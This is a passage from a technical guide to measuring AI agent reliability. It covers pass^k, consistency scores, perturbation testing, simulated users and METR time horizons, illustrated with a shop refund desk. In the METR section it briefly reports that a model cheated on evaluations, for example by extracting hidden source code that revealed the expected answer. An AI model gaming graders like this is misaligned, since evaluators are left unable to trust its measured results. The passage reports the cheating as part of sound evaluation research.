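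pass^4 is the chance of getting the *same* request right four times, so it matters directly for a job that recurs, such as a nightly stock report. It is not the chance that four customers in a row get the right result. If each customer brings a request drawn at random from the 100, that chance is 0.75^4, or 31.6%, with either agent, because it depends only on the average success rate. For a refund desk, pass^4 is useful indirectly, because it helps show whether failures are concentrated in certain requests. The shop can route requests like Agent A's 40 weak tasks to staff if it can recognise them when they come in, but Agent B has no such group.

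pass@k is useful when someone can tell which attempt worked. A programmer with a good set of automated tests can let an agent try four times and keep the patch that passes. A refund desk mostly can't, since a failed first attempt may already have refunded the lamp. Failed runs also tend to look like successful ones. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models on Thinkingbox, and 67% of them had ended cleanly, after changing a record, with no error in the last tool result.

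### Twenty runs of 507 business tasks

Thinkingbox, from Microsoft and several universities, is the largest test of repetition discussed here. Li and colleagues tested 18 models on it, running each 10,140 times. The best model, Claude Opus 5, fell from 66.5% to 47.5%, as mentioned earlier. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open-weight model, fell from a pass@1 of 51.70% to a pass^20 of 10.93%.

These drops are far smaller than they would be if all tasks were equally difficult. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance of passing each task, its pass^20 would be 0.665^20, or about 0.03%. The expected number of tasks passed in all 20 runs would be less than one, but it passed 241. Its successes are concentrated on tasks it nearly always passes, partly because its pass rate varies by type of business. It passed 81% of retail runs and 50% of hotel booking runs. For Qwen3.8-27B, equal difficulty would give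 a pass^20 of about 0.0002%, but it passed 38 tasks in all 20 runs.

| Model | pass@1 | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | In 1 to 19 runs | In none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 closely resemble the hypothetical Agent A and Agent B. Their average scores differ by one point, but the number of tasks passed in every run was more than three times as high for GPT-6 Astra, and the number failed in every run was nearly five times as high. Kimi-K3 passed some runs and failed others on four out of five tasks, and its pass@20 of 93.9% was the highest of all 18 models.

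The counts are a better basis for comparison than the published pass^20 figures. Li and colleagues state that they use the shortcut, and Qwen3.8-27B's 10.93% is consistent with that, since its count of 38 out of 507 tasks is only 7.5%. But Claude Opus 5's 47.53% is exactly 241 out of 507, so that row was probably calculated differently. They use the shortcut because the unbiased estimator gives zero for any task with fewer than k successes, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. That is a fair reason, but the shortcut also gives Grok-4.3 a pass^20 of 0.72%, even though it never passed any task in all 20 runs. A tester with 20 runs per task can avoid the problem by reporting the unbiased pass^5.

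Some of the measured inconsistency may come from technical errors rather than the agents, because Thinkingbox counts provider errors and other system errors as failures. In a sample of 9,157 conversations from 15 sets of runs, 63 (0.7%) ended in a technical error. If these errors occurred at random at that rate, a perfect agent would have a pass^20 of about 87%.

Repeated runs can also show how a change to an agent affects its performance. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B with a version further trained on similar tasks. The success rate rose by 4 to 15 points in all five lines of business, but pass@5 and pass@20 barely changed, and those changes were not statistically significant. The most likely explanation, which they also give, is that training made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already solve sometimes. Although the average improved, the observed success rate fell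 on 126 tasks and rose on 291, and many of these changes were small enough to be due to chance.

### Why results differ between runs

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied why agents give inconsistent results on the same task. They used OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates a desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. An agent built on GPT-5, a model from 2025, solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs and about 36% in all ten, so roughly four tasks in ten gave mixed results. They then tested three possible causes, with three runs per task in each setting.

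Randomness in the model is an obvious possible cause of mixed results. A language model usually picks each next piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. For three small models, the team set the temperature to zero and used software that keeps the model's arithmetic the same however busy the server is. pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B. All three still gave mixed results, presumably because the computer itself does not behave identically each time. Making the agent reuse one plan, written before its first attempt, didn't consistently help either.

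Unclear instructions mattered more. One task was to add an entry on the researcher Yann LeCun, taken from Google Scholar, to an existing spreadsheet. The rewritten version named the file, listed the six columns in order, and specified which of the citation figures to use. Rewriting the tasks this way raised pass^3 from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5 and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a smaller gain for Kimi 2.5.

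The team could see the grader's code when they wrote these clarifications, which affects how to interpret the gain. If a request has two reasonable readings and the grader accepts only one, an agent that switches between them across runs will pass some and fail others, even if it carries out both readings flawlessly. The task is then at least partly at fault. A tester who finds many tasks with mixed results should reread the tasks' wording before blaming the agent.

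An agent can also resolve an unclear request by getting feedback. When a simulated user told Kimi 2.5 only that it had failed and should try again, up to five times, its pass^3 rose from 35.7% to 49.6%. When the user also explained what was wrong, pass^3 rose to 63.4%. Real customers would give less precise feedback than a simulated user with access to the grader's criteria, and a shop can't always undo a refund to try again.

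The third possible cause is that the agent chooses a different plan each time, and some plans are more likely to fail than others. A model compared earlier runs of a task, noted what had worked and what had failed, and wrote guidance for the next attempts. After two rounds, pass^3 on the clarified tasks rose from 57.6% to 65.1% for GPT-5 and from 38.2% to 42.4% for Kimi 2.5, but fell slightly from 67.3% to 66.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call varying plans a key driver of unreliability. The evidence for this is weaker than for unclear instructions, because one of the three models didn't benefit and guidance drawn from past successes also teaches the agent how to do the task, besides making its plans more consistent.

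### Scoring the consistency of outcomes

pass^k mixes ability with consistency, since an agent can have a low pass^k because it can't do the tasks at all. Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure of consistency alone. They run each task K times, take the observed success rate p̂, and score the task as

outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

The agent's score is the average of its task scores. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five results agree, 0.36 if one differs, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

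The first version of the formula did not work. It was

1 − s² / (p̂(1 − p̂))

with negative values set to zero, where s² is the sample variance of the K results, the kind that divides by K − 1. For results that are only ever pass or fail, s² equals p̂(1 − p̂) × K/(K − 1). The fraction is therefore K/(K − 1) for every mixed task, whatever the mix. With five runs it is 1.25, the score is −0.25, and the formula turns that into zero. An agent that passed four runs out of five got the same zero as one that passed two. Four readers independently reported the mistake, and Princeton corrected it by using the variance actually observed and comparing it with the largest possible value, 1/4. Since 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂) equals (2p̂ − 1)², this gives the present formula.

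The corrected score still flatters inconsistent agents when K is small. Take a task on which the agent's success is a coin flip, so that the score should be 0. In five runs, all results agree with a probability of 2/32, one differs with a probability of 10/32, and they split three to two with a probability of 20/32. The average score is

(2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04) / 32 = 0.20

With K runs per task, the bias is 1/K for an agent that succeeds half the time, because the variance of its observed success rate p̂ is 1/(4K) and the formula multiplies that by four. A tester can remove this bias by replacing the score S with (K × S − 1)/(K − 1). On Princeton's results site, the outcome consistency of 15 agents ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs per task, the correction lowers these to about 0.44 and 0.84.

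An agent that fails five times out of five gets full marks because the score is meant to be independent of ability. Rabanser and colleagues add that predictable failures are easier to manage. Agent A's true score is 0.70, including 0.10 from the tasks it never solves. Agent B's is 0.25, and the shop would be right to prefer A.

An agent can score high on outcome consistency by failing the same tasks every time, which is probably why some models were more consistent on the hardest GAIA tasks. The least accurate of the 15 agents completed 16.7% of its tasks and scored 0.80 for consistency, while one that completed 66.5% scored 0.69. Anyone who reports outcome consistency should also report the success rate, or instead give the numbers of tasks that the agent always, sometimes and never passed.

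### Consistency of actions and cost

Two runs can reach the same result through different sequences of actions. Rabanser and colleagues compare these sequences in two ways, each over every pair of runs at a task. The first measure compares how often each type of action occurs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between two distributions. The second compares the order of the actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer one. Each score is 1 minus the average distance, so identical runs score 1.

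Suppose the refund agent finds the customer, checks her identity, reads the order, reads the policy, issues the refund and sends a confirmation. In a second run, it reads the policy before the order. The types of action are the same, so the first measure is 1. Turning one six-action sequence into the other takes two edits, so the second measure is 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67.

All 15 agents scored higher for consistency in the types of action they took (0.77 to 0.90) than in the order of those actions (0.58 to 0.78). They tended to choose similar tools each time but use them in a different order.

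Whether this matters depends on the actions. In a third run, the agent issues the refund before checking the customer's identity. This run also differs from the first by two edits out of six, so a serious breach of the rules gets the same score, 0.67, as a harmless swap. Varied routes do no harm if each one reaches the right final state, follows the rules, and leaves nothing half-done when a run stops midway. An agent that sometimes charges a card before checking the stock fails the last condition, even if every completed order is correct. Some variety is useful, because an agent with several routes may get round an unexpected obstacle, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving these measures out of an overall score where flexibility is welcome. For the refund desk, a direct check that the identity step comes first is more useful than either measure.

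Resource use can vary as well. For each resource, such as money, time or calls to the model, the tester divides the standard deviation across runs by the mean. The consistency score is e^(−v), where v is the average of these ratios. If four successful refunds cost $0.10 each and a fifth costs $0.60, the mean and standard deviation are both $0.20, so the ratio is 1 and the score is 0.37. Rabanser and colleagues include only successful runs, because a run that gave up early would otherwise count as variation in resource use. The 15 agents scored between 0.68 and 0.81, with more variation in open-ended web tasks than in customer service. An agent that uses the same large amount of resources every time gets a perfect score, so this measure too should be reported with average resource use.

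### Keeping the conditions the same

These measures assume that only chance differs between runs, so the tester has to keep everything else the same. Each run needs a fresh copy of the database and the same date. In task 17, for example, the kettle arrived nine days ago. If the test clock follows the real one, repeating the task two months later changes the right answer. Thinkingbox fixes the time for each task, and its reviewers checked that every task returns to the same starting state.

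Runs also need separate sessions. If the agent keeps notes between conversations, it can reuse its work from the first run in the second, and the runs are no longer independent. A cache of model replies, which many teams use to cut costs, is worse because it can return the first run's answers and make any agent look perfectly consistent.

The model, harness and tools must stay fixed, and Milletarì and Kundu define their measures only for a fixed configuration of all three. Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name, so it helps to run the whole set of tasks in repeated rounds instead of running task 1 ten times before starting task 2. A change partway through will then show up as a difference between earlier and later rounds, rather than making some tasks look harder than others.

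Tests should use the same sampling settings the agent will have in use. Li and colleagues ran most of their models at a temperature of 1. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero wherever they could, but warn that this may overstate the reliability of agents that work best at a higher temperature. They left reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, at their default temperature because users can't change it. This may partly explain why smaller models in the study were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

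The simulated user is harder to keep constant because its wording changes from run to run. That variation is realistic, but it has to be similar for every agent, and Li and colleagues found signs that it wasn't in Thinkingbox. They had two models check 19,390 of the user's replies for invented or contradictory facts. The checkers flagged 0.4% of the replies in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B and 23.9% in those with GPT-5.2. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of flagged replies, so the true rates are probably lower. Still, if the simulated user invents an order number, a run can fail even though the agent handled it correctly. When an agent passes a task in some runs and fails it in others, the tester should read the user's replies in the failed runs before blaming the agent.

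## Changing the conditions

Customers won't word task 17 the way the shop did, and the refund tool won't always work. A tester measures how much these differences matter by running the same tasks with and without a deliberate change and comparing the results. The unchanged version is the baseline.

### Designing the altered versions

The best guide to what to vary is the log of real requests and the record of past tool failures. For task 17, the shop might write these versions:

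| Condition | Altered version of task 17 | Is the right final state the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "kettle leaks. refund pls" | Yes |
| Irrelevant detail | The customer also complains about last spring's courier | Yes |
| Correction midway | She asks about the lamp, then says she meant the kettle | Yes, if she hasn't yet agreed to a refund |
| Tool timeout | The first call to the refund tool returns an error | Yes, if a retry can work |
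| Partial data | The order arrives without the price paid | Only if the agent can find the price elsewhere |
| Reformatted data | The delivery date reads 03/12 | Only if the date has one possible reading |
| Different simulated user | Another model plays the customer, with the same facts | Yes |

If altering a task changes the right final state, the comparison is no longer a fair test of the agent. Suppose a refund request is reworded as "Can you sort out this kettle?" A replacement would satisfy that wording as well as a refund, so an agent that offers one would wrongly seem fragile. A date of 03/12 could mean 3 December or 12 March, and only one of those may fall within the return period. Before running the tests, the shop should ask someone who hasn't seen the original to read each altered task and write down the right outcome. If the refund tool never recovers, the right outcome is a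 handover, and that version belongs with the tasks that can't be completed.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) adapts metamorphic testing, in which software testers alter a program's input in a known way and check how its results change. It pairs each change to the request with a statement of how the correct final state should change, which is usually not at all.

Sometimes the tester has to alter the grader as well. In *Consistency as a Testable Property*, Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) renamed variables and functions throughout software projects and converted the reference solutions to match. They also switched some function calls from JSON to XML, two formats for structured data, and updated the graders. They concede that a paraphrase can still subtly change what a task requires, and that this is hard to check.

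Testing at several intensities shows whether an agent fails after the slightest change or only after large ones. Gupta's light rewording swaps in synonyms, changes date formats and reorders instructions. The medium level adds distracting details, corrections and paraphrases. The paper numbers these levels 0.1 and 0.2, but the second isn't measurably twice as intense as the first. Its fault levels are easier to interpret because they give the share of tool calls that fail, which is 5–10% at the light level, 15–20% at medium and 25–30% at heavy.

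Making a change more intense doesn't always reduce accuracy further. Raj and colleagues paraphrased coding tasks three, six or ten times in succession, and accuracy declined gradually. When they instead added unused code to the projects, the agent did better at the middle density than at the lowest or highest, where it performed equally well. They suggest that the agent ignored code that was clearly unused.

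The tester should change one condition at a time, and alternate altered runs with baseline runs so that any change the provider makes to the model affects both. Testing seven conditions at two intensities, with five runs of each of the 100 tasks, takes 7,000 runs, plus 500 for the baseline. The tester can reduce this number by trying each condition at its higher intensity first and adding the lower one only where the success rate fell.

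Testing how an agent handles a rare fault is best done by causing the fault deliberately. If the refund tool times out in 2% of calls, 1,000 ordinary runs with one refund call each will contain only about 20 timeouts. The shop can instead make the tool time out once in every altered run, measure how often the agent recovers, and then use the 2% rate to estimate how often timeouts would cause failures in ordinary runs.

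### Measuring the effect

Let S₀ be the success rate at baseline and S₁ the rate under one altered condition. Two measures compare them:

drop in points = S₀ − S₁

robustness ratio = S₁ / S₀, or 1 if S₁ is larger

Falls from 90% to 85% and from 10% to 5% are both five percentage points, but the ratios of the new score to the baseline are 0.94 and 0.50. The ratio is useful for comparing agents of different ability, though it becomes erratic when the baseline is low.

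The cap at 1 prevents a gain under one condition from offsetting a loss under another when the tester averages the ratios. It also makes an agent look slightly fragile when a change has no effect. If chance alone makes the measured ratio 0.96 half the time and 1.04 the other half, the uncapped ratios average 1.00 and the capped ones 0.98. Publishing S₀ and S₁ alongside the ratio is therefore worthwhile.

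Neither measure shows which tasks changed. Suppose an agent passes 75 of the shop's 100 tasks as written and 72 after rewording, with one run of each. The ratio is 72/75, or 0.96, which looks reassuring. The individual tasks might look like this:

| | Passed when reworded | Failed when reworded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed as written | 55 | 20 | 75 |
| Failed as written | 17 | 8 | 25 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

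The agent lost 20 tasks and gained 17, so 37 results changed, with a net loss of three. To judge whether the rewording caused these changes, the tester needs to know how much the agent's results vary when the wording stays the same. Agent B from the earlier comparison has a 75% chance of solving every task. If the shop ran it twice on identical wording, it could expect 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 × 100, or about 37, results to differ, so the table would be no evidence that the rewording had an effect. Agent A has the same average but is uncertain on only 30 tasks, of which about 15 would change between repeat runs with the same wording. For Agent A, 37 changes would be strong evidence that the wording affects which tasks it can do. The tester therefore has to run the baseline at least twice to measure this variation.

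*CRM-Agent-Bench* made this comparison when it replaced one simulated user with another. Six agents each attempted all 555 tasks three times with GPT-6 Luna playing the customer and three times with Claude Haiku 5.5. Each agent's average success changed by between −0.12 and +1.98 points, and every 95% interval included zero. But 6.6% to 13.5% of the paired verdicts changed when the simulated user changed, compared with 4.9% to 9.6% between repeats with the same simulated user. For all six agents, more verdicts changed across simulated users than between repeats with either one, so the swap probably had a small effect on individual tasks that did not appear in the averages.

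With several conditions, the tester also needs an overall figure. One option is the success rate under the worst condition. Another is the average weighted by how often each condition occurs in use:

weighted average = w₁S₁ + w₂S₂ + … + wₙSₙ

where each w is a condition's share of requests and the shares add up to 1. The conditions must not overlap, so a customer who both writes in fragments and corrects herself needs a category of her own or a rule that assigns her to one.

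Suppose 70% of the shop's requests are ordinary, 20% include a correction and 10% are written in fragments, and the agent succeeds on 75%, 70% and 50% of them, respectively. The weighted average is 0.70 × 75 + 0.20 × 70 + 0.10 × 50, or 71.5%, and the worst case is 50%, for requests in fragments. Of 200 requests a day, the shop can expect 57 to fail: 35 ordinary ones, 12 with corrections and 10 in fragments. Raising the success rate in the worst condition to 75% would lift the average by only 2.5 points. But without that improvement the same people would keep getting poor service, because customers who write in fragments probably do so every time.

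As with the mixture of request types, the average depends on the weights. If fragments made up 30% of requests and ordinary ones 50%, it would fall to 66.5%. The worst-case result is unaffected by the weights but depends on how many conditions the tester tries. If an agent's true success rate is 75% under each of ten conditions and the tester measures each with 100 independent runs, the lowest of the ten results will average about 68%. The tester can remove this bias by running the agent again under the apparent worst condition and using only the new results.

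### Rewording and faults in one design

Gupta's benchmark combines repeats, rewording and tool faults in what it calls a reliability surface:

R(k, ε, λ) = average over tasks of pass^k, with requests reworded at level ε and tools failing at level λ

R(1, 0, 0) is the ordinary success rate, and the other points show the success rate as the pressures increase. The 20 tasks cover scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping, and a program grades the final state. Gupta tested two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, in two harness designs. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. Reflexion adds a step in which the model reviews its failures. Each combination of model and harness attempted every task twice at each of three levels of rewording, both with and without faults, for a total of 480 runs per model.

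Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of runs (155 of 160) with the original wording and 88.1% (141 of 160) with medium rewording, a ratio of 0.91. These figures pool both harnesses and both fault levels. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 95.0% to 88.8%.

A difference of 14 runs is weak evidence, especially with so few tasks. Each task accounts for eight of the 160 runs, so the whole drop could come from two tasks that careless rewording made impossible for any agent. The results for rewording and faults together are also doubtful. One chart gives success rates of 96.88% with neither and 84.0% with both. Neither figure is a multiple of 1.25%, as every rate should be with only 80 runs per model in each setting.

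Gupta also tested the fault types separately, again with 80 runs each. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs with timeouts only, 97.5% with partial responses only, and 93.75% with rate limits, which make a tool refuse calls that come too quickly. With a mixture of faults, they succeeded in 96.25%. That is only two more successful runs than with rate limits alone, and only about a quarter of the faults in the mixture are rate limits, so the result is weak evidence for Gupta's suggestion that variety may help agents adapt. The logs show agents abandoning tasks after a rate-limit error instead of trying again, which a developer could fix by having the harness wait and retry.

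The simulated faults are also milder than some that will occur at the refund desk. For a timeout, the benchmark returns an error without calling the tool, so retrying is always safe. In a real shop, the refund may go through even though the confirmation is lost. The test should include both kinds of timeout. The agent can't tell them apart, so it should always check for an existing refund before retrying.

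Because the faults are random, the same setting affects long tasks more than short ones. At the medium level, 17.5% of calls fail. The scheduling tasks averaged 2.1 calls without faults, so about two-thirds of those runs would have no failed calls. The travel tasks averaged 5.4 calls, so only about a third would have none. A tester who compares the two groups would partly be measuring task length.

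Both models are now far behind the best, and two runs per setting are too few to show much about consistency, as Gupta acknowledges. The paper advises expecting 70–80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark, which goes beyond its results. The design is worth copying with more tasks, more runs and current models.

### Comparing trajectories across equivalent requests

A change in conditions can alter how an agent works before it affects the success rate. After a rewording, for example, the refund agent might read the policy after issuing the refund instead of before, and still get the amount right in every test. But trajectories also differ between repeated runs under the same conditions, so a difference between one original run and one altered run is weak evidence that the change had an effect. Raj and colleagues' method compares the difference between conditions with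 the variation within each.

For each task, the tester collects at least two runs of the original and two of the altered version, and scores how similar each pair of trajectories is, with 1 for identical ones. The result for the task is

D = (average similarity among original runs) + (average similarity among altered runs) − 2 × (average similarity between original and altered runs)

Suppose the original runs have an average similarity of 0.80 to one another, and the altered runs 0.78. If the average similarity between the groups is 0.79, D is 0, and the change has made no visible difference. If the between-group similarity is 0.60, D is 0.38, because runs from different groups are much less alike than runs from the same group. D is an unbiased estimate of the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions.

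With M tasks, the test statistic is

T = √M × (average of D) / (standard deviation of D)

If the change has no effect and there are many tasks, T exceeds 1.645 about 5% of the time. With 100 tasks, an average D of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.20, T is √100 × 0.05 / 0.20 = 2.5, so chance is unlikely to explain the result.

The tester can run this on the types of action or on their order, both of which Rabanser and colleagues also compare. The Jensen–Shannon divergence still works for types, but the usual edit distance for order isn't safe to use in the formula, because converting it into a similarity score may not give a valid one. Raj and colleagues therefore use the global alignment kernel, which adds up contributions from every way of aligning two sequences instead of using only the best alignment.

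The theory assumes that all tasks produce the same distribution of trajectories, which is false for a shop where some customers want refunds and others want an address changed. This matters less than it seems to, because if a change has no effect, D averages zero for each task, however different the tasks are.

The paper's companion test, for consistency of outcomes, is less useful because its starting hypothesis is that the agent is perfectly consistent, and a single disagreement between two runs disproves that.

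Raj and colleagues tested two agents, GPT-5-mini in the Codex harness and Kimi-K2 in OpenHands, on coding, data transformation and function calling tasks. Outcomes stayed fairly consistent when only the instructions changed, with scores between 0.75 and 0.90. Changes to the environment were more disruptive. When the agent had to fetch a bug description from an issue tracker instead of reading it in the request, Kimi-K2's accuracy fell to 25%. Its mix of actions stayed very similar (0.93), but their order changed considerably (0.55).

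Some of that change in order is expected, since an agent that has to query a tracker can't take exactly the same steps as one that doesn't. GPT-5-mini's order scored nearly as low (0.58). A significant T shows only that behaviour changed, so someone has to read the trajectories to find out whether it got worse.

The most extreme result was Kimi-K2's 0.1% accuracy when function calls had to be in XML. Reading its outputs showed that it wrote XML with mismatched tags and missing brackets, while the same calls worked in JSON. A business that uses only JSON could ignore this result, which is a good reason to choose test conditions from its own operations.

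Variation around the payment is more worrying than variation in the first look-ups, so Raj and colleagues also calculate an edit distance that gives more weight to later actions. For GPT-5-mini on the tracker tasks, the weighting raised the score for consistency of order from 0.58 to 0.74, so most of the variation came early. For Kimi-K2 on the data tasks, it lowered the score from 0.43 to 0.36, which suggests differences near the end.

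These comparisons used only the type of each action, not its full contents, so refunds of $42 and $420 would look identical if both were calls to the same tool. The paper found that explaining how runs diverged required finer detail, such as the command inside a tool call.

### Requiring success on every close variant

A tester can also require the agent to succeed on every task in a group of similar tasks, every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to questions that most people find easy. The benchmark, which Google DeepMind released in November 2026, has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. One prompt shows several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

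The benchmark tests models on single questions, without tools or a conversation, so its scores are not success rates for agents. Kelly and colleagues chose this format so that the results would reflect the model and not its harness.

Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, describes the scoring rule. Each family has a seed question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout but the same underlying logic. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly in four attempts each, which makes 16 correct answers. If p₁ to p₄ are its chances of answering the four prompts correctly, and the attempts are independent, then

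family pass^4 = average over families of (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)⁴

A model that always answers three of the prompts correctly and the fourth 90% of the time scores 0.9⁴, or 66%, on that family. Unlike the reworded refund requests, the variants may have different right answers, so the score reflects both whether wording matters and whether a skill carries over to closely related tasks.

According to Faisal, each model answered every prompt six times. The unbiased estimator for pass^k also works here if the tester applies it to each prompt and multiplies the four results. If a model gets 23 of a family's 24 answers right, the prompt with the error contributes a factor of 5/15, so a single mistake cuts the family's score from 100% to 33%.

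GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the 18 models, with a family pass^4 of 92.4%. It answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. If its errors had been spread evenly, it would have scored about 0.978^16, or 70%, so the errors must be concentrated in a few families. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. The top five all scored 100% on the most lenient measure, solving a family at least once in four attempts, so they were able to solve every family but didn't do so consistently. About 73% of all wrong answers came from misreading images, a problem that a text-only refund agent wouldn't have.

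These scores are lower than they would be on everyday questions in general because of how the questions were chosen. A seed question entered the benchmark only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts. This excluded questions that all five models always got right, which may be most simple questions. Faisal also reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt at the seed questions. That figure is more comparable to Astra's 97.8% than to its 92.4%, because the raters didn't have to get 16 answers right.

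A refund desk could build families in the same way. Task 17 might have three variants, one with a faulty toaster, one with a different price, and one with a customer who wants to keep two other items. Uncertainty calculations should then treat the family as one unit, because its four tasks tend to succeed or fail together. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the benchmark's confidence intervals are calculated this way, by resampling whole families.

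### How far simulated users stand in for real ones

Most of the refund desk's results depend on the simulated user. Swapping the model that plays the user, as *CRM-Agent-Bench* did, shows whether the results change with the model. The swap can't show whether either model behaves like a customer, and both may share unrealistic habits.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the 165 tasks of τ-bench, using the same agent throughout. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong, which can change how often the agent succeeds. On the refund desk, the agent doesn't have to ask for an order number and postcode if the customer gives them in her first message. If a customer doesn't object when the agent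 refunds the lamp, the agent has no chance to notice the mistake. The simulated users also often rated the agent more favourably than people did, so their satisfaction scores are poor evidence of service quality.

The direction of the error can depend on the task. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran τ-bench's shop tasks with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Compared with these people, simulated users made the agent look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. Such opposite errors can cancel out in an average. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of moderate tasks and 50% of hard ones with a simulated user, but on 80% and 60% with people. With equal numbers of moderate and hard tasks, the average is 70% in both cases, even though each simulated result is off by ten points.

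Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. A shop with many such customers could therefore get a misleading result about how well its agent serves them. Telling the simulated user to write in a dialect doesn't solve this unless someone checks the result against real speakers.

A simulated user should at least follow its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores this separately from the agent's performance, and states that the score measures adherence to the instructions, not human realism. A simulated customer could get a perfect score and still be more patient and better organised than real customers.

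Simulated users are still the practical choice for thousands of repeated runs and for comparing versions of an agent. To support a claim about real customers, the shop should also test a sample of tasks with people. It could recruit 60 customers, including some who write in the dialects and styles common in its log, and give each a few tasks with the facts but no script. The same agent would attempt the same tasks with the simulated user, and the shop would compare its success with real and simulated users, separately for easy and hard tasks and for each group of customers. Volunteers have less at stake than someone who has paid for a leaking kettle, so the first weeks of supervised use should serve as a further check.

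## Longer tasks and limited budgets

The refund desk's tasks are short. A colleague would deal with the leaking kettle case in about five minutes. The shop might also want an agent to find out why last month's refunds don't match the bank's records, which would take a colleague three hours. The longer task gives the agent many more chances to make a mistake, and each attempt costs far more, whether or not it succeeds. The tester therefore needs to know how the agent's success rate changes with task length, and how much time and money to allow.

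### METR's time horizon

METR measures the length of a task by how long skilled people need for it. For most of its tasks, it pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them, then takes the geometric mean of their successful times, an average on which one very slow attempt has less effect. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent gets six runs at each task, up to a limit on time and on tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. METR fits a curve to the results of the form

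S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where S(t) is the predicted success rate on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the rate is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%. At that point (t/h)^β is 1/4, so if β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

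A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always passed about a third, never passed another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project. If the shop's bookkeeper needs three hours to find the mismatch, a newcomer might need six, and the newcomer's time is the better guide to where the job falls on METR's scale.

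In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary listing, gives about 12.0 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR first reported about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, before correcting a mistake in its curve fitting.

Both estimates are close to the limit of what the tasks can measure. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the set of tasks it used, so the upper part of Sol's interval is mostly extrapolation. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, also in June, it could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability.

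Grading decisions can change a horizon even more. METR counted Sol's attempts to cheat as failures when it estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. If METR had counted such runs as successes, the estimate would have been more than 270 hours. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

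*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. A long time horizon on tasks that a program can grade is therefore weak evidence of how well a model does work that depends on judgment.

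The scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. They found that difficulty barely changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

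### A constant failure rate

A 50% horizon is of little use to a shop that needs an agent to be right 99% of the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to convert between the two. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, however far it has got, and can't recover from a failure. Its success rate then declines like the radioactivity of a sample,

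S(t) = e^(−λt)

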